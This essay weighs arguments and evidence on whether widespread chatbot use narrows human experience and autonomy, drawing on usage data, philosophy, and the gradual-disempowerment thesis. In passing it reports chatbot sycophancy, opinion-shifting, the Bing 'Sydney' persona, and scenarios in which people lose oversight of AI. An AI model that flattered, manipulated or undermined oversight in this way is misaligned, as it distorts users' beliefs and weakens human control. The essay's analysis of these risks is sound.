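# Does Widespread AI Use Narrow Human Experience and Autonomy? The Arguments and the Evidence

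## What narrowing would mean and how it could be measured

People now use AI chatbots for writing, learning, making decisions and company. Narrowing human experience and autonomy would mean reducing the variety of what people do, feel, make and choose, and their capacity to direct their own lives. Critics argue that widespread AI use is doing both. Others reply that the effects are small, that they depend on how a person uses the tool, or that earlier technologies had much the same effects. The systems at issue are mostly large language models, which developers first train to continue text, using large amounts of it, and then to answer people.

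### How many people use AI, and for what

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (July 2026) reports that over a billion people use conversational AI each week. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users of the company's products in September 2026. In early December, the Chinese outlet DoNews relayed a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in February, and more than 100 million paying users (*ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*).

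Weekly user figures may count some people more than once, though. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points to a footnote in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a September 2025 study by OpenAI staff and academic economists (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues). The study counted logged-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie, so someone with two accounts or two devices could appear twice. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way. Use also varies widely between countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with over 100 expert contributors, found that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

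What people ask ChatGPT for has changed considerably in two years. OpenAI publishes monthly statistics on a sample of one million consumer ChatGPT messages, which a language model sorts by topic. Using these statistics, Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, found that practical guidance has overtaken writing. Practical guidance includes how-to advice, tutoring, ideas, and health and fitness questions.

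| Share of consumer ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Related to work (any topic) | 51.6% | 32.2% |

Requests for information make up roughly another fifth (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Data*). All of these are shares of a growing total, so people may well write more with ChatGPT than they did in 2024 even though writing's share has fallen. The sample leaves out business accounts, users under 18, people who opted out of having their data used for training, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Leaving out Codex may account for some of the fall in programming's share.

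For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a large count that does not depend on OpenAI, 65,689 adults in the United States shared 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. Health was the most common subject, at one conversation in ten. The United Nations panel, citing other research, says that one in four chatbot conversations relates to health or wellness. Part of the gap is probably because some conversations touch on health without being mainly about it. How a researcher defines a category can more than double the result, and "narrowing" is a much vaguer category than health.

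People use AI for many different things, which also limits how far any single finding generalizes. An experiment on essay writing applies to about a fifth of what consumers do with ChatGPT. Two thirds of messages are now unrelated to work, and many of these ask for advice, which most directly involves the user's own choices.

### Autonomy and its parts

Bengio and colleagues treat autonomy as the capacity to set goals that reflect one's own values and to govern one's actions accordingly. One part of it is authenticity, which means that a person's beliefs, values and wishes are their own and not the product of manipulation or distortion. Another is agency, the ability to make choices and act on them. Both depend on competence, which is the understanding, planning and self-control that people need to judge their own reasons and carry out their decisions.

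Each part can fail on its own. For example, a woman might ask a chatbot whether she should leave her job. Chatbots are prone to sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. If the chatbot praises the plan she already had until her doubts disappear, her authenticity is in question, even if she then acts on it energetically. If she does what the chatbot recommends without making up her own mind, she has given up some agency. And if two years of asking chatbots to weigh her options have left her unable to compare two employment contracts without help, she has lost competence, even if every answer was sound.

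Bengio and colleagues sort the research along similar lines. On competence, they discuss cognitive offloading, which is handing a mental task to a tool or another person, and automation bias, the habit of trusting an automated answer over contrary evidence. On self-control, they discuss emotional dependence, including dependence on AI companions (chatbots designed for emotional or social conversation). They also consider the information people use to make decisions. AI can make medicine or science easier to follow, but its errors and flattery can distort what people believe. Intervening is difficult, they note, because people often choose to hand work to AI for convenience. That choice can be an exercise of autonomy, and a rule that made people do the work themselves would go against their wishes.

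Some philosophers judge autonomy by whether people endorse the motives they act on. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguished a desire from a desire about one's desires. His unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to be moved by that desire, so when he takes it he acts on a motive he rejects. Gerald Dworkin defined autonomy similarly in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), as the capacity to reflect on one's motives and to accept them or try to change them. On this view, someone who gladly hands their tax return to a chatbot loses no autonomy, but someone who talks to a companion app until three every morning, and wishes they didn't want to, fails the test.

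An outside influence can shape a person's reflection as well as their motive. A flattered user may look back on a choice and sincerely approve of it. Dworkin therefore required that the reflection be free of manipulation. This makes the test fairer and much harder to apply, because asking people whether they endorse their choices is no longer enough. In situational disempowerment, a chatbot leads someone to false beliefs, to value judgments that are not their own, or to actions against their values. Researchers try to identify such cases without relying on the person's own endorsement.

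Joseph Raz argued that autonomy also depends on a person's circumstances, which must offer an adequate range of options. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he imagined a man trapped in a pit with enough food to live on, who can decide when to eat and sleep but little else. The man may endorse every one of these decisions and still not lead an autonomous life, because his options are too limited. Raz judged adequacy by the variety of options rather than their number, so a hundred nearly identical choices would not be enough.

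Raz's test gives no simple answer for AI. A chatbot that suggests three careers doesn't remove the others, but a person can hardly choose an option they never hear of. The chatbot may also open new options, for example to someone who could not afford a lawyer or read the language of a form. To apply the test, a researcher has to know what the person would have considered without the chatbot, which is rarely recorded.

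### One person's range and the differences between people

"Narrowing" can describe one person's choices or a whole group's, and a group's choices can narrow while each member's broaden. Suppose ten people each choose a film on two evenings. On the first evening they choose alone. Each person stays within the one genre they always watch, and the group picks ten different films. On the second evening all ten ask the same chatbot for something outside their usual taste. It recommends film A to five of them, film B to three and film C to two. Each film is new to the person watching it, but the group now watches three films instead of ten.

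Individual range is the variety of things one person does, feels, makes or considers. Collective diversity is how much people differ from one another in those respects, and this literature calls a fall in it homogenization. Individual range can grow while collective diversity falls. Suppose ten people used to choose from one genre each and picked ten different titles among them. Now each chooses from two genres, but the group picks only three different titles. None of the ten would notice the homogenization, since each person's own choices have become more varied.

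The size of the fall in variety depends on how it is measured. The number of titles drops by 70%, from ten to three. The chance that two people picked at random chose different films drops less, from 100% to 69%. Ten people form 45 pairs, and on the first evening all 45 differ. On the second evening 14 pairs match: ten among the five viewers of film A, three among the three viewers of film B, and one between the two viewers of film C. The other 31 pairs still differ.

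The result depends just as much on what people would have chosen without the chatbot. Posters, reviews and friends would still have influenced them, and perhaps on the first evening seven of the ten would have gone to the same heavily advertised release while the other three each chose a different title. That makes four titles, with 24 of 45 pairs (53%) differing. Compared with this baseline, the chatbot reduces the number of titles from four to three, which indicates homogenization, but raises the share of differing pairs from 53% to 69%, which indicates the opposite.

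The opposite is also possible. A chatbot that remembers each user's taste could recommend only westerns to one person and only musicals to another. Each person's range would shrink, while the group would stay as varied as before.

Homogenization is also distinct from lost autonomy. All ten viewers of A, B and C might endorse their choice on reflection and still have the whole catalogue open to them. Conversely, a manipulative system could push ten people toward ten different films, preserving the group's diversity but damaging everyone's authenticity. Evidence that AI makes people's output more alike is therefore not, without further argument, evidence that it makes them less free.

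Data on how people use a chatbot can measure only part of this narrowing. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT for a broader range of tasks over time. This may have made their lives more varied, or they may now be using ChatGPT for things they used to do in many other ways.

### Products, people and time

A change in what someone writes with AI is not necessarily a change in the writer. If someone drafts a letter with a chatbot and it comes out more conventional than their usual style, that doesn't show that the writer has changed. To find out, a researcher has to look at what they write next without the chatbot. Sometimes both change at once. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which help from a chatbot shifted both the opinions in a text and the author's own opinions toward those the model suggested.

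Changes in people also differ in how long they last. An opinion may shift during a session and drift back within a week. A skill may decline while someone relies on a tool and return with practice, or it may not return, which is the concern behind the term "deskilling" (losing an ability through lack of practice). Researchers cannot distinguish temporary changes from lasting ones with a single measurement right after use. They need to measure again later, without the tool, and few studies have done so.

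### What each kind of study can show

In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, or to different versions of a task. The groups start out alike on average, so a later difference comes from the assignment or from chance. Researchers often report this difference as an effect size, a standardised measure that lets readers compare studies that use different scales. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and also when they held a more favourable view of AI. The second result is a correlation, even though it comes from an experiment, because researchers can randomly assign how much effort a correction takes but not people's attitudes. Experiments also tend to be short and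 artificial, and by the time they are published, few people may still use the model they tested.

Before-and-after comparisons follow people through a real change in their work. One clinical study that Bengio and colleagues describe found that clinicians' tumour detection without AI was about 6% lower after some months of AI-assisted diagnosis. Because the AI was off for both measurements, this is a change in the clinicians and not just in their output. But other things, such as the workload or the mix of patients, may change over the same months, and without a comparison group researchers can only argue that those changes don't explain the result. A single later measurement also doesn't show whether the skill would come back.

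Chat logs show what very large numbers of people do when no researcher has set them a task. Bengio and colleagues report an analysis by OpenAI itself, which found that about 0.15% of users active in a given week show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If that share still held for 1.2 billion users, it would come to 1.8 million people a week. Logs can show that a pattern exists and roughly how common it is, but not what caused it, because they contain no record of users before their first message or of similar people who never sent one. This is a serious gap for emotional attachment, because some studies suggest that people who are already vulnerable use AI more heavily. More detailed categories don't reveal causes either. The data behind OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) divide work requests into 165 activities across nearly 100 countries, but still describe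 only what people asked for.

Surveys can measure things that logs miss, such as how people feel and what they do away from the screen. In a survey of 666 people that Bengio and colleagues cite, heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a scale of critical-thinking behaviours, and cognitive offloading statistically mediated the link. Heavy use may weaken critical thinking, but people who dislike effortful thinking may also use AI more often, and a survey taken at one moment cannot separate the two effects. The scale also relied on people's ratings of their own thinking, which may not match how well they think.

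Surveys of public expectations are even weaker evidence, though they circulate widely. In July 2025, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) asked American adults how AI would change human capacities by 2035. Of those surveyed, 52% expected deep or revolutionary change. Asked whether the change would be for better or worse, 25% said mostly worse, 9% said mostly better and 41% said about equally both, while 20% did not know. On most specific traits, including willingness to think deeply and ability to act independently, pessimists far outnumbered optimists.

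These answers are forecasts from people who cannot observe what they would have been like without AI. The center had put the same questions to a group of experts six months earlier. The public was gloomier than the experts about decision-making, creativity and curiosity, while the experts were somewhat gloomier about trust in shared values. More educated respondents were more negative, which reverses the usual pattern for new technologies. These results describe public opinion, and even wide agreement that AI will dull curiosity would not be a measurement of curiosity.

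### What researchers do not yet know

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the Safety Report that the evidence is thin. Researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy in people's use of AI, and it is hard to assess in practice under any definition. One team can measure a skill and another a feeling of control, and both can report their results as findings about autonomy. Outside researchers also have little access to real conversations, which the companies hold. The Rutgers panel has eased that problem since the report came out in February 2026, but only for people who volunteered to share their chats, who may differ from those who would refuse.

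Only a few early long-term studies exist because the habits are new. Bengio and colleagues think this gap is most pressing in education, where a child's first years with AI may shape how skills and habits develop, and where it is hard to tell a short adjustment to a new tool from a lasting change. The United Nations panel reached much the same view five months later, describing the existing evidence on autonomy as snapshots that do not show how effects build up over time.

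The largest gap in measurement concerns effects on whole societies. Small losses of individual autonomy might add up, for example if people's judgment weakened so far that they could no longer oversee the AI systems they rely on. Bengio and colleagues call such possibilities highly speculative and note that no method yet exists to detect or measure effects on that scale. Experiments are poorly suited to measuring them because they compare people who use AI with people who do not. Once most of a society uses AI, even those who abstain read the texts, hear the opinions and watch the films that everyone else chose with its help.

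## The case that AI use narrows experience and weakens autonomy

Critics who think AI narrows people's lives draw on philosophers who wrote about dental probes and wood stoves decades before chatbots, and on psychologists, computer scientists and researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI. Their arguments start from different premises, so evidence against one may not weaken another. For example, someone might doubt that chatbots make people think alike and still believe that they are bad for friendship.

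### What a tool adds and what it removes

The American philosopher Don Ihde studied how instruments alter perception. In one of his examples, a dentist who runs a steel probe over a tooth feels small cracks that a fingertip would miss, but no longer feels that the tooth is warm and wet. Ihde (1979) argued in *Technology and the transformation of experience* that no use of technology is neutral in this respect. The book review *What Things Do (Part 4)* quotes the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek's more general rule that technological mediation always strengthens some aspects of what people perceive and weakens others.

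A chatbot's summary of a long report similarly makes the conclusions easier to see, but makes it harder to see the doubts and examples from which a reader might have formed a different view. The dentist can put down the probe and use a finger, but someone who has read only the summary often doesn't know what it left out. FutureLearn's *What can we learn from Don Ihde?* outlines Ihde's four kinds of relation between people and technology. In one of them, people deal with a machine almost as they would with another person. Chatbots fit that description, and people can easily mistake a fluent reply for a complete one.

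Ihde's premise does not by itself show that AI narrows experience. Printed books and human teachers also strengthen some parts of experience and weaken others, and Ihde stressed that "non-neutral" means neither good nor bad. To show that experience becomes narrower and not just different, a critic has to add that people use the same tool for more and more purposes, that it leaves out the same things each time, and that they stop consulting the originals. Researchers could check this by comparing what readers of summaries know with what readers of full texts know, and by counting how often each group later opens another original. If summaries led people to reports they would otherwise never have found, the tool would have widened their experience despite its omissions.

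Albert Borgmann, a philosopher at the University of Montana, made a stronger claim about loss. *The Difference Between Things and Devices* (Borgmann, 1984) compares a wood stove with central heating. The stove provided warmth, but it also gave the family a place to gather and each member a job. The mother built the fire, the children kept the firebox full and the father cut the wood. Central heating supplies only the warmth. Borgmann called the stove a "thing", an object inseparable from the skills and relationships around it. He called the heating plant a "device", which delivers a result through hidden machinery and requires nothing of the user. Such a result is "available", in his terms, when people can have it instantly, anywhere, safely and easily.

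A chatbot is close to a perfect device in this sense. Someone who asks it for a wedding speech gets the speech without spending an evening remembering the couple. The user also sees almost none of the machinery. Borgmann remarked in 1984 that the "friendliness" of microcomputers showed how wide the gap had become between what everyone could use and what almost nobody understood.

His argument has three premises. An activity can be worth doing apart from its result, a device delivers the result while removing the activity, and people do not replace the activity with anything equally engaging. He thought only some burdens were worth keeping. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Albert Borgmann (1937-2023)* contrasts dying of cholera, a bad burden in his view, with the effort of cooking for friends, a good one. Borgmann (2000), in *The Moral Complexion of Consumption*, recommended cheerfully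 accepting devices in health care, transport and utilities, while keeping meals, music, sport and other practices that demand attention and skill central to life.

Time diaries could test whether people replace what they give up. If people who stop writing their own letters and planning their own meals spend the saved hours on passive entertainment, that would support Borgmann. If they spend those hours playing the piano or seeing friends, using a chatbot has given them more time for the practices he wanted to protect. He admitted in 2000 that evidence on how people divide their time in this way was "scattered and indirect". Researchers have since looked for his pattern in the workplace, as in the ethnographic study *Human Values and Digital Work*. Such studies can show what the pattern looks like, but not how common it is.

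The premise about the value of the activity is more vulnerable. Verbeek objected that Borgmann had conflated the effort a result requires with the meaning people find in an activity. A CD player removes most of the effort of hearing an orchestra, but it allows more people to listen closely. Other critics thought Borgmann had romanticised the past, when keeping a fire going was urgent and often drudgery. Borgmann replied to some of these objections that things and devices lie on a continuum, with many mixed cases. That is reasonable, but it means a critic of AI has to argue the case separately for each activity, and the case is strong for the wedding speech but weak for an insurance claim.

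### Lost friction

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and clinical psychologist at MIT, thinks people develop empathy by coping with others who misunderstand them, need help at bad moments and sometimes leave. She thinks they cannot develop it with a partner who is always available and always agreeable. "Vulnerability is really where empathy is born," she said in WFDD's *If bot relationship feels real, should we care it’s not*. She reported in Harvard Gazette's *Why virtual isn’t actual, especially when it comes to friends* (2023) that people she has interviewed like chatbot friendship because it removes the stress, which worries her.

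Turkle's book *Artificial Intimacy* (2026) makes the argument through cases, a few of which Cooperman (2026) describes in an essay of the same name about the book. An eight-year-old boy in Chicago talks to his grandparents in China and to ChatGPT on the same phone, and regards them as the same kind of thing. A man asks a chatbot whether he is emotionally withholding, and trusts the answer because the chatbot has no feelings of its own. Turkle expects that children who grow up with such a companion on their phones will not develop the capacity for reciprocity, the give and take between people who both have needs.

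She fears a cycle in which a person turns to a chatbot because it is easier than a friend, and gets used to constant approval. Friends then seem more demanding, so the person sees them less and gets less practice at dealing with them. *What's at Stake* (2026), a statement by the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, describes much the same cycle. Turkle told Hayes (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are*, that people "start to judge our human interactions by what the chatbot can deliver".

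Christine Rosen, a historian at the American Enterprise Institute, extends the argument beyond relationships. In *The Extinction of Experience* (2024) she defends waiting, writing by hand and meeting people face to face, all of which technology has made easier to avoid. Waiting, for example, gives people practice in patience and leaves their minds free to wander. Most of her examples involve smartphones and other screens, but a chatbot that answers at once and drafts every message would remove more occasions for waiting and writing.

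Both writers assume that the difficulty teaches people something. Some of it does, since learning to apologise is unpleasant and would be hard without someone to apologise to. But a teenager whose classmates mock everything he says may learn only to keep quiet, and some hours with a patient chatbot could make his next conversation with a person easier. The argument depends on how much friction helps, and whom, which neither Turkle's interviews nor Rosen's examples can establish. Both writers also treat agreeableness as a fixed feature of chatbots, although developers can train a chatbot to disagree or to encourage its user to go back to a friend.

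A good test of Turkle's case would randomly assign people to use a companion chatbot or not for many months, then measure whether they make up after quarrels and can tell what others are feeling. Asking their friends would be more informative than asking them. Turkle's case would be stronger if the chatbot users did worse, particularly if the heaviest users' friends reported the largest change. It would be weaker if users rehearsed difficult conversations with the chatbot and then handled the real ones better. The cycle also depends on people giving up time with friends, which studies of companion chatbots have begun to measure.

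Researchers would also need to separate the effect of chatbots from an older trend. In After Babel's *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI*, Turkle describes people in the 2010s turning from talk to text to avoid the stress of meeting face to face. If people were already talking less before chatbots, conversation would probably have kept declining somewhat without them.

### Systems that return the patterns of the past

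Turkle calls chatbots mirrors because they reflect their users' feelings back at them. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, also compares AI to a mirror in *The AI Mirror* (2024), but one that reflects humanity's recorded past. Reflecting a shared past to everyone would tend to make people more alike, unlike reflecting each user's own habits.

Vallor points out that AI models learn from what people have already written and drawn, with all its gaps and prejudices, and reproduce the dominant patterns. She follows the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset in thinking that human beings have no fixed nature and must continually make themselves. She therefore fears that people who ask AI how to live will tend to repeat old answers when they need new ones.

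Zhivar Sourati, Alireza Ziabari and Morteza Dehghani of the University of Southern California describe the mechanism in more detail in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), a review of existing research. They published their argument in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in March 2026. Training data overrepresents the languages and views of wealthy, mostly English-speaking populations. Models learn to predict the next word, so they favour likely continuations over rare ones. Developers then tune them on people's ratings of their answers, which makes them more helpful but further reduces their stylistic variety. People absorb the models' phrasing and framing into their own work, some of which becomes training data for the next model.

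Suppose, for example, that 60% of people open a condolence letter with phrase A, 30% with phrase B and 10% with phrase C. Two letters picked at random would open differently 54% of the time. A model that reproduced these proportions exactly would leave that variety unchanged, even if everyone used it. But many systems let the developer make likely words even more likely. One common setting squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

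| | People alone | First model | Model trained on the first model's letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase A | 60% | 78% | 94% |
| Phrase B | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Phrase C | 10% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| Chance that two letters open differently | 54% | 35% | 11% |

The example assumes that everyone sends the model's version unchanged and that the second model learns from nothing else. With real users and mixed data, the fall would be slower. Sourati and colleagues describe the narrowing as inherent in predicting the next word, which is a weak step in the argument because prediction alone preserves the mix. The loss comes from the sharpening, tuning on ratings, and millions of people asking similar questions of the same few models. Developers can change the first two.

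Sourati and colleagues apply the mechanism to three kinds of diversity, the first of which is language. People's word choices carry traces of their region, age, class and personality, and text from a model carries fewer of them. An email polished by a chatbot may therefore lose the features that made it recognisably the writer's. People who never use AI can be affected too. Sourati told Grimmett, in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, that someone whose acquaintances all speak in a certain way would feel pushed to match them to seem credible.

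Perspective, the second kind, covers people's beliefs, values and ways of framing a question. Models tend to give mainstream opinions, often Western ones. A user can ask for a particular group's view, such as what farmers think of a new law, but the answer is often close to the group's average and leaves out the disagreements within it. The same suggestions also reach millions of people. In the past, what came to mind depended partly on a person's own surroundings and memories, which differed from place to place.

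The third kind is reasoning. Sourati and colleagues cite research in which Menominee children, who are Native American, often grouped animals by ecological relationship, such as a shared habitat, while European-American children tended to group them by biological category. Both ways are sensible. But developers train and test models mainly for correct answers, and have had great success with chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out a solution step by step. Users who see this format every day might come to regard it as the proper way to think, and trust intuition or analogy less. They also tend to accept a suggestion that seems good enough instead of working out what they wanted, and so give up some agency even when the suggestion is fine.

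The evidence for the three parts is uneven. Researchers have measured convergence in writing style and in creative work, and in experiments, people's views have shifted toward a model's slant. Most of the evidence on reasoning concerns the models themselves. Nobody has shown that years of reading step-by-step answers make people worse at other kinds of thinking, and Sourati and colleagues list the lack of long-term studies among their open questions. Researchers could test this by asking a large group of people every year to solve problems without AI, using problems that can be solved by several methods. If heavy users as a group came to use fewer different methods while light users did not, the argument would have direct support. The number of methods might instead rise if chatbots taught people ones they didn't know.

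Developers now also train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and a model trained this way can reach a solution that nobody has written down. This is a further difficulty for Vallor's version, which assumes that a system built from the past can do little more than repeat it. Her argument holds up better for questions of value, such as how to raise a child or what to do with one's life, where answers can't be checked this way and a model has little to learn from except what people have already said.

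### Adaptation

Many users are content with their chatbots, but the literature on adaptive preferences gives reason to doubt that they would notice if their lives had become poorer. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox is content only because he has stopped wanting what he cannot have. The economist Amartya Sen gave a grimmer example from a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with about one in forty of the widows. Sen's explanation was that the widows had learned to expect little, not that they were healthier.

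Borgmann thought something similar happened with devices. In his 2000 article he wrote that the decline stays hidden because it looks like liberation from labour and discomfort. People enjoy a new device while they remember the burden it removed, and take it for granted as the memory fades. They do not go back to the old activity, because by then they have also forgotten what it was like. A person who has not written a letter unaided for five years may honestly say they don't miss doing so.

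The argument therefore has two premises: that AI use reduces people's real options, and that people stop wanting the options they lose. If both hold, neither satisfaction surveys nor people's sincere endorsement of their own choices can show that nothing was lost.

The comparison with the fox is weaker than it looks, though, because the fox could not reach the grapes, whereas most people who use a chatbot for letters could still write one themselves. Their options shrink only if they lose the skill or if other people change too, so that nobody answers letters any more or the bank closes the branch where a clerk used to explain the forms. A critic has to show that this has happened. People also stop wanting things for good reasons, as when someone gives up ironing shirts after realizing it was never worth the time.

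Elster suggested a way to tell adaptation from an informed preference. When an option becomes available again, people who gave it up only because it was out of reach should regain interest, while those who gave it up because of something they learned about it should not. To test this with AI, researchers could set up a writing group that meets without chatbots, offer members lessons and company, and ask them after a few months what they prefer. If most members chose to carry on, their earlier contentment with chatbots would look like adaptation. If they went back to the chatbot with relief, it would look like an informed preference. The result would not be conclusive, because volunteers may already have doubts about AI, and habit can pull people back to something they would rather leave.

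Without some test like this, no evidence could count against the argument, because a critic could treat complaints as proof of harm and contentment as proof of deeper harm. Users' satisfaction neither rules out a loss nor proves one, so independent measures help. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, accept that culture largely determines what people want, but still think researchers can assess how different cultural patterns affect people's welfare.

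### Small delegations and large institutions

Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well so far for two reasons. People influence these systems by voting, choosing what to buy and going on strike, and, less visibly, the systems depend on people to run. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a song or a belief needs people to pass it on. If AI takes over these roles, that dependence disappears, and votes, purchases and strikes lose influence as well. Kulveit and colleagues call the result gradual disempowerment. It can happen without any AI system seizing power or even disobeying, because each one can follow its instructions while the institution around it has less and less reason to do what people want.

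Kulveit and colleagues' account of culture bears most directly on narrowing. Harmful ideas have always spread, they argue, but those that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear along with those communities. AI systems can now write, recommend and circulate ideas, and as they take over more of this work, an idea's survival will depend less on whether it benefits people. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example, though they acknowledge that the actual harm was slight. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes behaved as a volatile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies then behaved similarly after a few lines of prompting. Sydney survived partly because AI models reproduced it easily.

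In the milder version of their scenario, human culture might even flourish. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures have little influence on the states around them. A survey of the range of individual experience would show an improvement, because each person could have more to read, watch and make, even if people together had less say in where culture was going.

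Kulveit and colleagues argue that public objections may not stop this process, because the pressures behind it reinforce one another. Companies that gain from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, which makes further replacement easier. If the state then supports the people who lost their jobs, they depend on its payments, while it no longer needs their taxes. The nearest existing parallel is a state that is funded by oil revenue and can ignore its citizens. But Norway, whose democratic institutions predate its oil, has remained a democracy through decades of large oil revenues, so dependence on citizens is evidently not the only thing that keeps a government responsive.

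Jedlička (2026) objects more broadly, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, that the feedback loops in such scenarios only increase risk, and that society slides into disaster without serious opposition. Historically, people have interpreted new technologies, organised against some of them and changed their course. They also resist things that seem to threaten their freedom, which psychologists call reactance. Jedlička expects conflict, which could redirect or reverse the trend, and thinks the expectation of powerful AI may itself cause major disruption. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect competition to defeat it, and most of their case depends on that forecast.

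"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes ways to track the loss of human influence, such as measuring the share of popular content that AI produces and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make. These figures would measure reliance on AI, which is not quite the same as lost influence. If AI wrote most television drama, for example, audiences could still decide which series survived. A better test would track both over time, checking whether shifts in public opinion still change policy and boycotts still hurt companies as AI takes on more of the work. If they still did after many years in countries where AI did most of the work, that would seriously weaken the paper's claim that replacing human work with AI erodes human influence.

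The link between people's private use of AI and this outcome is also weak. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a complaint gives up very little control, and a million people doing so would not obviously reduce anyone's power over the company that receives the letters. The argument is much stronger where AI replaces workers, taxpayers or officials, because those roles gave people leverage. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, even people who never used a chatbot would lose that leverage.

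## The case that the narrowing is overstated or nothing new

People who doubt that AI narrows lives also differ in their reasons. Some think critics are repeating an old alarm, or that a tool can become part of a person's mind. Others point to what people gain from AI, or to their right to hand over work they do not want. Someone can accept one of these claims without accepting the rest. A historian might find the worry about chatbots familiar and still think earlier worries were partly justified.

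### Earlier alarms

The complaint that a tool makes people look wiser than they are is about 2,400 years old. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of Theuth, an Egyptian god who invents writing and presents it to King Thamus as an aid to memory. Thamus replies that learners will stop exercising their memories, rely on the written marks, and have "the show of wisdom without the reality". He adds that an inventor, like a fond father, is a poor judge of what the invention does to its users.

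Much of this could be about chatbots, but Socrates's other complaint fits them less well. He says a written speech gives the same answer whatever one asks it and can't defend itself when readers misunderstand. People can question a chatbot, which will rephrase or defend what it wrote. That removes a defect of books, though it may also make the show of wisdom more convincing.

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben describes many later alarms. In the eighteenth century, people worried about "reading mania" and linked novels to recklessness and immorality. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941, the paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema, and compared them to alcoholics. Comic books, television, video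 games and social media caused similar alarm.

In Orben's account, the cycle begins when a technology spreads quickly and people connect it with a problem that already worries them, such as youth violence. Politicians take up the issue, which can win them headlines, and leave it to scientists to find answers. The scientists have no theory carried over from the previous technology, so they start with the broadest question, such as whether radio harms children. They ask only later which children it harms, which programmes are responsible and how. By then a newer technology has caught the public's attention, and research starts over.

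Orben wrote before chatbots were common, and mostly about children's leisure, so her examples leave out much of what people do with AI. But her advice still applies. She wants researchers to study one distinctive use of a technology, in a specified group and over a specified period, and to explain how much the effect matters. By that standard, whether AI makes people less creative is too broad a question.

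In Orben's account, alarms about new technologies fade because something newer comes along, not because research has shown the old one to be harmless. Her history therefore doesn't support sceptics who go further than she does and infer that the alarm over AI is probably false because the earlier ones were. Suppose research had confirmed one of ten past alarms, refuted three and never settled the other six. Counting the unsettled alarms as false would make nine in ten wrong, but among the settled ones it would be three in four, and four cases are a small sample to rely on. Orben expects that someone will eventually invent a truly harmful technology, and she wants society to be able to recognise it quickly.

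An alarm can also be right about a loss that people later consider worth it. Professional reciters in Plato's Greece knew long stretches of Homer by heart, which hardly anyone does today. Thamus may have been right that writing would weaken memory, but few people would give up writing to get it back. The fact that people raised similar alarms before therefore doesn't show that earlier technologies did no harm, since the harm may have been real but smaller than the benefit. Whether AI offers an equally good exchange depends on what people lose this time.

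### Gilbert's doubts about deskilling

Sam Gilbert, a cognitive neuroscientist at University College London who studies cognitive offloading, doubts that AI will cause widespread deskilling. In *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?* (Pillay, 2026), he says that people said much the same about Google and television, so anyone who thinks AI is different needs "a really good argument".

Gilbert distinguishes having less reason to use an ability from losing it. Maps gave people less reason to memorise routes, but people can still memorise them. He accepts that technology can discourage people from doing what is best for them, but doubts that it changes basic human abilities. BOLD's *EdTechnical Series 5 Episode 1*, a podcast on AI in education, features a similar distinction, between losing particular information and losing an underlying ability. For example, a woman who no longer knows her sister's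 phone number could still learn it in a minute.

Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, give a reason to doubt that relying on AI does much to weaken basic abilities such as working memory and selective attention. Research on cognitive training has generally found that practice improves performance on the trained task and little else. If years of practice do so little for these abilities, going years without it may not weaken them much. But schooling does seem to change them modestly, so offloading mental work to AI over decades, or from early childhood, might too.

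Cash and colleagues are much less reassuring about learned skills, which people acquire and keep through practice, and expect them to suffer when people hand the whole task to AI. This matters for autonomy because much of the competence people need to direct their own lives is learned. Someone with an excellent working memory may still be bad at comparing two employment contracts, spotting a weak argument and planning a month's spending. A weaker incentive is enough to stop people practising such skills. Critics can therefore accept most of what Gilbert says and still worry about competence.

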